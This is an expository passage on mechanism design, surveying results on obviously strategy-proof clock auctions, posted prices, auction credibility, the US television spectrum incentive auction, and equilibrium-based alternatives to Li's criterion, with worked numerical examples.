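Bade and Gonczarowski describe a clock auction for a bottle of wine, followed by another for a violin. One bidder takes part in both, and everybody else bids in only one. The violin bidders know nothing about the wine auction. Suppose the bidder who takes part in both values the wine at 4 dollars and the violin at 20, and the price of the wine has reached 3. If she stays in, she may lose both auctions and gain nothing. If she leaves, she may get the violin for free and gain 20. Leaving the wine auction doesn't affect the price of the violin,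 but she can use that fact only by comparing the two choices case by case. Bade and Gonczarowski prove that with two or more goods, no OSP auction in which losers pay nothing can guarantee the best allocation, even if each bidder values a set of goods at the sum of their separate values.

The simpler format can lose much of the total value. In *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Ron (2023) studies auctions of $m$ items to $n$ bidders whose values add up, or who each want only one item. If nobody can lose by taking part and the auctioneer never pays bidders, no OSP mechanism without random draws can guarantee more than $1/\min\{m,n\}$ of the best total value. A clock auction that sells everything as one lot guarantees that much. Suppose Ann values a bottle of wine at 10 dollars and a violin at nothing, and Ben values them the other way round. If they are sold as one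 lot, the same person gets both, for a total value of 10 dollars instead of 20. With ten objects and ten bidders who each value a different one, a single lot loses nine tenths of the value. Separate sealed second-price auctions would lose none of it if everyone bid honestly.

The result depends on how many values are possible. If every item is worth 0, 5 or 10 dollars to each bidder, the auctioneer can price every item at 5. Bidders take turns picking the items worth 10 to them, then take turns picking the ones worth 5. A bidder gains nothing by buying an item worth 5 to her, so she has no reason to take it in the first round, and the final allocation is the best possible.

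These are worst cases under a strict criterion. Many people would probably treat the wine and the violin as two separate auctions, each of which they can play well. Ron's bound measures what a designer loses by insisting on Li's definition. She may be able to lose less and still get a format people can handle.

The auctioneer can also do better by randomizing. The first bidder to act has no obviously dominant strategy, because the auctioneer knows nothing yet about the others. Ron and Schoepflin (2025), in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, solve this by questioning a random sample of bidders and using their answers to set prices for the rest. On average, this achieves at least a quarter of the best total value when a bidder's value for a set of items is the sum of the items' separate values, and about 37 percent when each bidder wants only one item.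 They also prove that no OSP mechanism of this kind can guarantee more than 87.5 percent, but the exact limit is unknown.

Simplicity does not account for all the value lost in complicated auctions. When goods are substitutes, a planner who could ignore incentives would get a constant share of the best value with a manageable amount of communication. According to *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (2026), the best known strategy-proof mechanisms without random draws do worse by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of items. Ron and Schoepflin observe that the best known strategy-proof mechanisms with random draws are already OSP for such preferences. Li's criterion therefore loses the most value where preferences are simplest, because there the sealed format would work perfectly in theory.

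A designer can also settle for an open auction that does not meet Li's test. Ausubel's rising-price auction for identical units matches the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result when each extra unit is worth less to a bidder than the last. *The Tiered Clinching Auction with Applications to Carbon Offset Markets* (2026) extends this to a special case with different goods. But Gul and Stacchetti showed that a rising-price auction cannot reveal enough information to reach that result for substitutes in general.

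### What half of the best result means

Posting prices is simpler still. Each buyer comes once and buys what she wants from what is left. Feldman, Gravin and Lucier (2014), in *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices*, prove that a seller can set prices that achieve at least half of the best total value on average, whatever order the buyers arrive in. The result assumes that goods are substitutes, that buyers' values are independent, and that the seller knows how likely each value is. It is consistent with Ron's bound, which applies to a designer who knows nothing about the likely values and wants a guarantee for every possible case.

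For a single item, the seller sets the price $p$ at half the average of the highest value. Let $\pi$ be the chance that somebody buys. The seller's average revenue is $p\pi$. With probability at least $1-\pi$, the item is still there when the buyer with the highest value arrives, and her average gain from it is then at least $2p - p = p$. The total is at least

$$p\pi + p(1-\pi) = p,$$

which is half of the best possible average.

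The loss is usually smaller. Suppose two buyers have independent values, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20 dollars. The higher value averages 13.33 dollars, so the price is half that, or 6.67 dollars. Somebody buys eight times out of nine, and the buyer's value also averages 13.33 dollars, so the average value achieved is 11.85 dollars, or 89 percent of the best possible average.

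But in some cases a posted price does achieve only about half of the best possible average value. Suppose Ann arrives first and always values the item at 10 dollars, while Ben values it at 1,000 dollars one time in a hundred and otherwise at nothing. Giving it to whoever values it more yields 19.90 dollars on average. At a price of up to 10 dollars, Ann buys it, which yields 10 dollars. At a higher price only Ben ever buys, which also yields 10 dollars on average. A clock auction would yield the full 19.90 dollars, because the seller wouldn't have to decide whether to sell to Ann before hearing from Ben.

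Collecting all the answers before deciding helps in larger problems too. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2022) studies sales such as that of 100 concert tickets to groups of different sizes. In a clock auction, each group faces its own rising price and can leave, and the sale ends when there are enough tickets for the remaining groups. The seller learns what a group would pay only by raising its price until it leaves, and a group that leaves cannot return. Without information about likely values or the use of random draws, no clock auction can guarantee a fixed share of the highest possible total value, even when the only choice is between one large group and many small ones.

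With that information, the seller can offer each group a single price, wait for every reply and then choose the best set among those who accepted. The loss is at most a factor that grows like $\log\log k$, where $k$ is the number of largest possible sets of groups that fit. With logarithms to base 2, $\log\log k$ is 4 when $k$ is 65,536, although the formula leaves out a constant. Posted prices have a much worse guarantee here, because the seller has to serve everyone who accepts.

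In some problems, requiring OSP may sacrifice very little. Valenzuela-Stookey (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice*, considers a hospital that assigns cases to doctors, who can each insist on keeping their current mix of cases. If letting doctors choose can improve the assignment at all, some short OSP menu can improve it too. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is, and the best menu is still hard to compute.

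### Time, privacy and collusion

Bidders can submit sealed bids at any time, and the seller can compare them quickly, but a clock auction needs every bidder's attention while the price rises. Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, note that some internet advertising auctions must finish within milliseconds, which leaves no time for several rounds. They also cite a study by Athey and colleagues of US Forest Service timber sales, which found that sealed bids attracted more small bidders and could raise more revenue. A likely reason is that a small firm expects to lose an open auction to any rival with a higher value, but can win a sealed pay-your-bid auction if that rival bids too low.

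Clock auctions protect the winner's privacy but can expose the losers' limits. If the painting sells for 9 dollars, the auctioneer learns only that the winner would have paid at least 9. In a sealed second-price auction he learns her exact limit, and he may use it to overcharge her. Akbarpour and Li quote a stamp auctioneer whose wife discovered that he had charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. But if the clock shows when bidders drop out, everyone learns what the losers were willing to pay, which a sealed auction can keep from their rivals.

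Visible exits also help bidders who collude. Suppose Ann values the painting at 10 dollars and Ben values it at 9, and he agrees to leave at 1 dollar in return for a share of her profit. If he stays in, she notices at once and can bid up to 10, so he gains nothing by breaking the deal. In a pay-your-bid sealed auction, Ann has to bid about 1 dollar to get the bargain, so Ben could secretly bid 1.50 and gain 7.50. Much of this difference comes from the pricing rule, because Ann could also protect herself in a sealed second-price auction by bidding 10, but visible exits also show who kept the deal.

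OSP formats protect against joint deviations, but this protection does not cover payments made after the auction, and Ben gains only because Ann pays him later. Auctioneers therefore need other defences. Art and wine auctioneers usually keep the winner's identity secret so that members of a ring can cheat on each other, and the rules of the 2017 US spectrum auction forbade bidders to tell each other their bids. A designer could also hide the exits, but live bidders in the Berlin experiment were less accurate when they could not see them.

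### Promises one bidder can check

Telling people that a mechanism is strategy-proof works only if they believe it, and they have some reason not to. Li recounts that the American residency match once wrongly told medical students that honest ranking was in their best interest, and that Google made the same mistake about its advertising auctions. Li thinks both errors were unintentional. Neither the students nor the advertisers could have detected them from their own results.

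Li's second theorem about OSP concerns an auctioneer who exchanges messages with each participant in private and then announces a result. A participant can hold him to a promise only if she would notice him breaking it. Li proves that a choice rule has an OSP format exactly when the promises participants can hold him to are enough to make the prescribed play optimal for each of them, whatever the others do and whatever else the auctioneer does within those promises.

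In a clock auction, the auctioneer can promise a bidder that her price will only rise, that she may leave for free at any step, and that she will pay the current price if she wins. She can check all of this. In a sealed second-price auction, he promises to charge the second-highest bid, which she never sees. She can check only that she pays no more than she bid. If that limit were his only obligation, bidding her full value of 10 dollars would be unwise, since he could charge her 9.99.

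The theorem does not cover whether the auctioneer would want to cheat. Akbarpour and Li add the auctioneer's incentives. They call a deviation from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, and an auction credible if no safe deviation is better for the auctioneer than following the rules. Charging 99 dollars to a winner who bid 100 is safe even if the second-highest bid was lower, because the winner cannot rule out a second-highest bid of 99. The auctioneer earns more this way, so the sealed second-price auction is not credible.

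"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" proves that no auction that maximises the seller's average revenue can be static (each bidder makes one sealed move), strategy-proof and credible at once. The theorem assumes that bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution, and that only the winner pays.

| Revenue-maximising format | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price sealed bid | Yes | No | Yes |
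| Second-price sealed bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending clock | No | Yes | Yes |

The clock is credible even when bidders take part by telephone and can't hear each other. Suppose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20 dollars, so the best reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell, is 10. If the last rival drops out at 12, the seller can sell for 12 or invent a rival and push the price to 14. The remaining bidder stays until 14 only three times in four, so cheating brings the seller 10.50 on average.

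Without the reserve price, the seller might be tempted to keep raising the price after the last rival leaves. If that rival left at 6, the seller would get 6 by stopping there and 7.14 on average by going on to 10. Credibility therefore depends on both the format and the reserve. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that the revenue-maximising clock also passes a stronger test of credibility. If the seller is obliged to sell, the clock is credible whatever he believes about bidders' values, according to *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (2026).

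### A clock for television stations

The US auction of television broadcasting rights shows why a designer might accept the drawbacks of a clock auction. Milgrom and Segal designed the part that paid stations to go off the air. Stations that would interfere with each other cannot share a channel, so the Federal Communications Commission had to work out which ones could stay by fitting up to 3,000 stations into the remaining channels, subject to 2.7 million possible conflicts.

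The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism would have required an exact solution to this problem. With an approximate one, truthful bidding would generally no longer have been a dominant strategy. With falling offers, the Commission only had to check whether a station that quit could still get a channel. If the software could not find one in time, the auctioneer could stop lowering that station's offer and buy the station. This may make the auction more expensive, but it does not change the station's best strategy.

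Such a clock can buy out the wrong stations. Suppose one channel is left, and station D interferes with both E and F, which do not interfere with each other. Staying on the air is worth 50 million dollars to D and 30 million each to E and F. The best plan is to buy out D, because staying on the air is worth more to E and F combined. But if all three get the same falling offer, D leaves the auction first, at 50 million, and takes the channel. E and F no longer fit, so the government buys both for 50 million each.

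The designer can improve on this without making the auction harder to play, for instance by offering D twice as much as E or F because it blocks both of them. E and F then quit at 30 million, and the government buys D for 60 million. But if F were worth only 5 million, this rule would fail, because the best plan would be to keep D on the air, and E would quit first and block D.

Only the designer has to worry about this. We don't know whether the stations quit at the right moment, because outsiders rarely know what such rights are worth to their owners.

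### When confusion pays the designer

Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, question whether a mechanism should be simple just because people are easily confused. (This is Jiangtao Li, not the Li who defined obvious strategy-proofness.) They assume only that people avoid obviously dominated strategies, and ask whether a designer might earn more from a confusing mechanism no matter how people resolve their confusion.

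In their main example, scaled up here to dollars, a platform arranges trades between Ann and Ben and charges the buyer a $10 fee. An asset is worth $0 or $20 to Ann and $10 or $30 to Ben. Both values are low 40 percent of the time, both are high 40 percent of the time, and each of the two mixed cases has a 10 percent chance. In the best OSP mechanism, the platform first asks Ann whether she will sell at $0. If she refuses, it asks Ben whether he will sell at $10. If both refuse, there is no trade. This happens only when both values are high, so the platform collects its fee 60 percent of the time and earns $6 on average.

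The platform can add a third step and ask Ann whether she will sell at 20. When both values are high, she now sells. But if the asset is worth nothing to her, she no longer has an obvious answer to the first question. She gets 0 if she sells at once, while refusing might let her sell later at 20. Trade happens whichever she chooses, so the platform always earns 10.

Ann bears the risk, because if she refuses and Ben agrees to sell at 10, she has to pay 20 for an asset that is worthless to her. Given her low value, this happens four times in five, so refusing costs her 12 dollars on average. The example is a good argument for complexity only if the designer cares about the platform's profit and not about confused traders.

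Other complex mechanisms never earn the seller less than the simple one and sometimes earn more. One is a clock auction that lets bidders jump to a higher price. If the price is 3 dollars, a bidder who values the item at 10 dollars might jump to 6. Jumping can never help her, but she needs contingent reasoning to see this, because jumping might win her 4 dollars and waiting might win her nothing. The seller gets more if the bidder jumps and the same if she doesn't.

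This advantage depends on people avoiding obviously dominated strategies. In Ohio and Berlin, some bidders in live clock auctions dropped out well before or after the price reached their values, which is obviously dominated, so an extra option could lead to worse mistakes than the model allows. Li and Dworczak also prove results in favour of simplicity, including that when one object is for sale, no complex mechanism is certain to earn more on average than the best OSP auction, however bidders resolve their confusion.

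### Judging a mechanism by experienced play

Velez and Brown (2026) argue in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* that Li's test is too strict for experienced players, who often come close to an equilibrium, though not always one in which everybody plays a dominant strategy. A designer therefore needs to know which equilibria people are likely to approach.

One regularity in experiments is that people choose actions with higher average payoffs at least as often as actions with lower ones. An approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium is one that such play can come arbitrarily close to. Suppose Ann and Ben each own a house and each prefers the other's. Under top trading cycles, they swap if each points to the other's house. If both point to their own, neither can gain by changing alone, so this is also an equilibrium. But if there is any chance that Ben will point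 to her house, Ann does better on average by pointing to his, so according to the regularity she will do that at least half the time. The same is true of Ben, so play that follows the regularity can't get close to the equilibrium in which they don't trade.

The second-price auction can earn the seller less. Suppose bids are whole dollars from 1 to 10, Ann values the painting at 10 dollars and Ben at 9, and both know this. Ann bids 10. Ben loses with any bid from 1 to 9, so he has no reason to prefer one of them and may choose at random. Ann still gets the painting, but the seller gets 5 dollars on average instead of 9.

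Ben can change the price without changing his own payoff, and economists call a rule that allows this bossy. Velez and Brown prove that asking people directly for their preferences gives the intended result in every such equilibrium, whatever people know about each other, if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and nobody can change the outcome without changing her own payoff. Top trading cycles, median voting and the uniform rationing rule meet both conditions. Median voting has no OSP format, and neither does top trading cycles with three or more people.

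The second-price auction also passes if every bidder thinks any combination of rival values is possible, because Ben might then bid low and lose a painting he could have bought at a profit. This fits a common belief among experimenters that strategy-proof mechanisms work better when people know less about each other.

Velez and Brown's theory fits the oldest evidence less well, because Kagel and Levin's students kept overbidding even though they did not know their rivals' values. Its guarantee also applies only if play gets close to equilibrium, and families who rank schools just once have no chance to practise.
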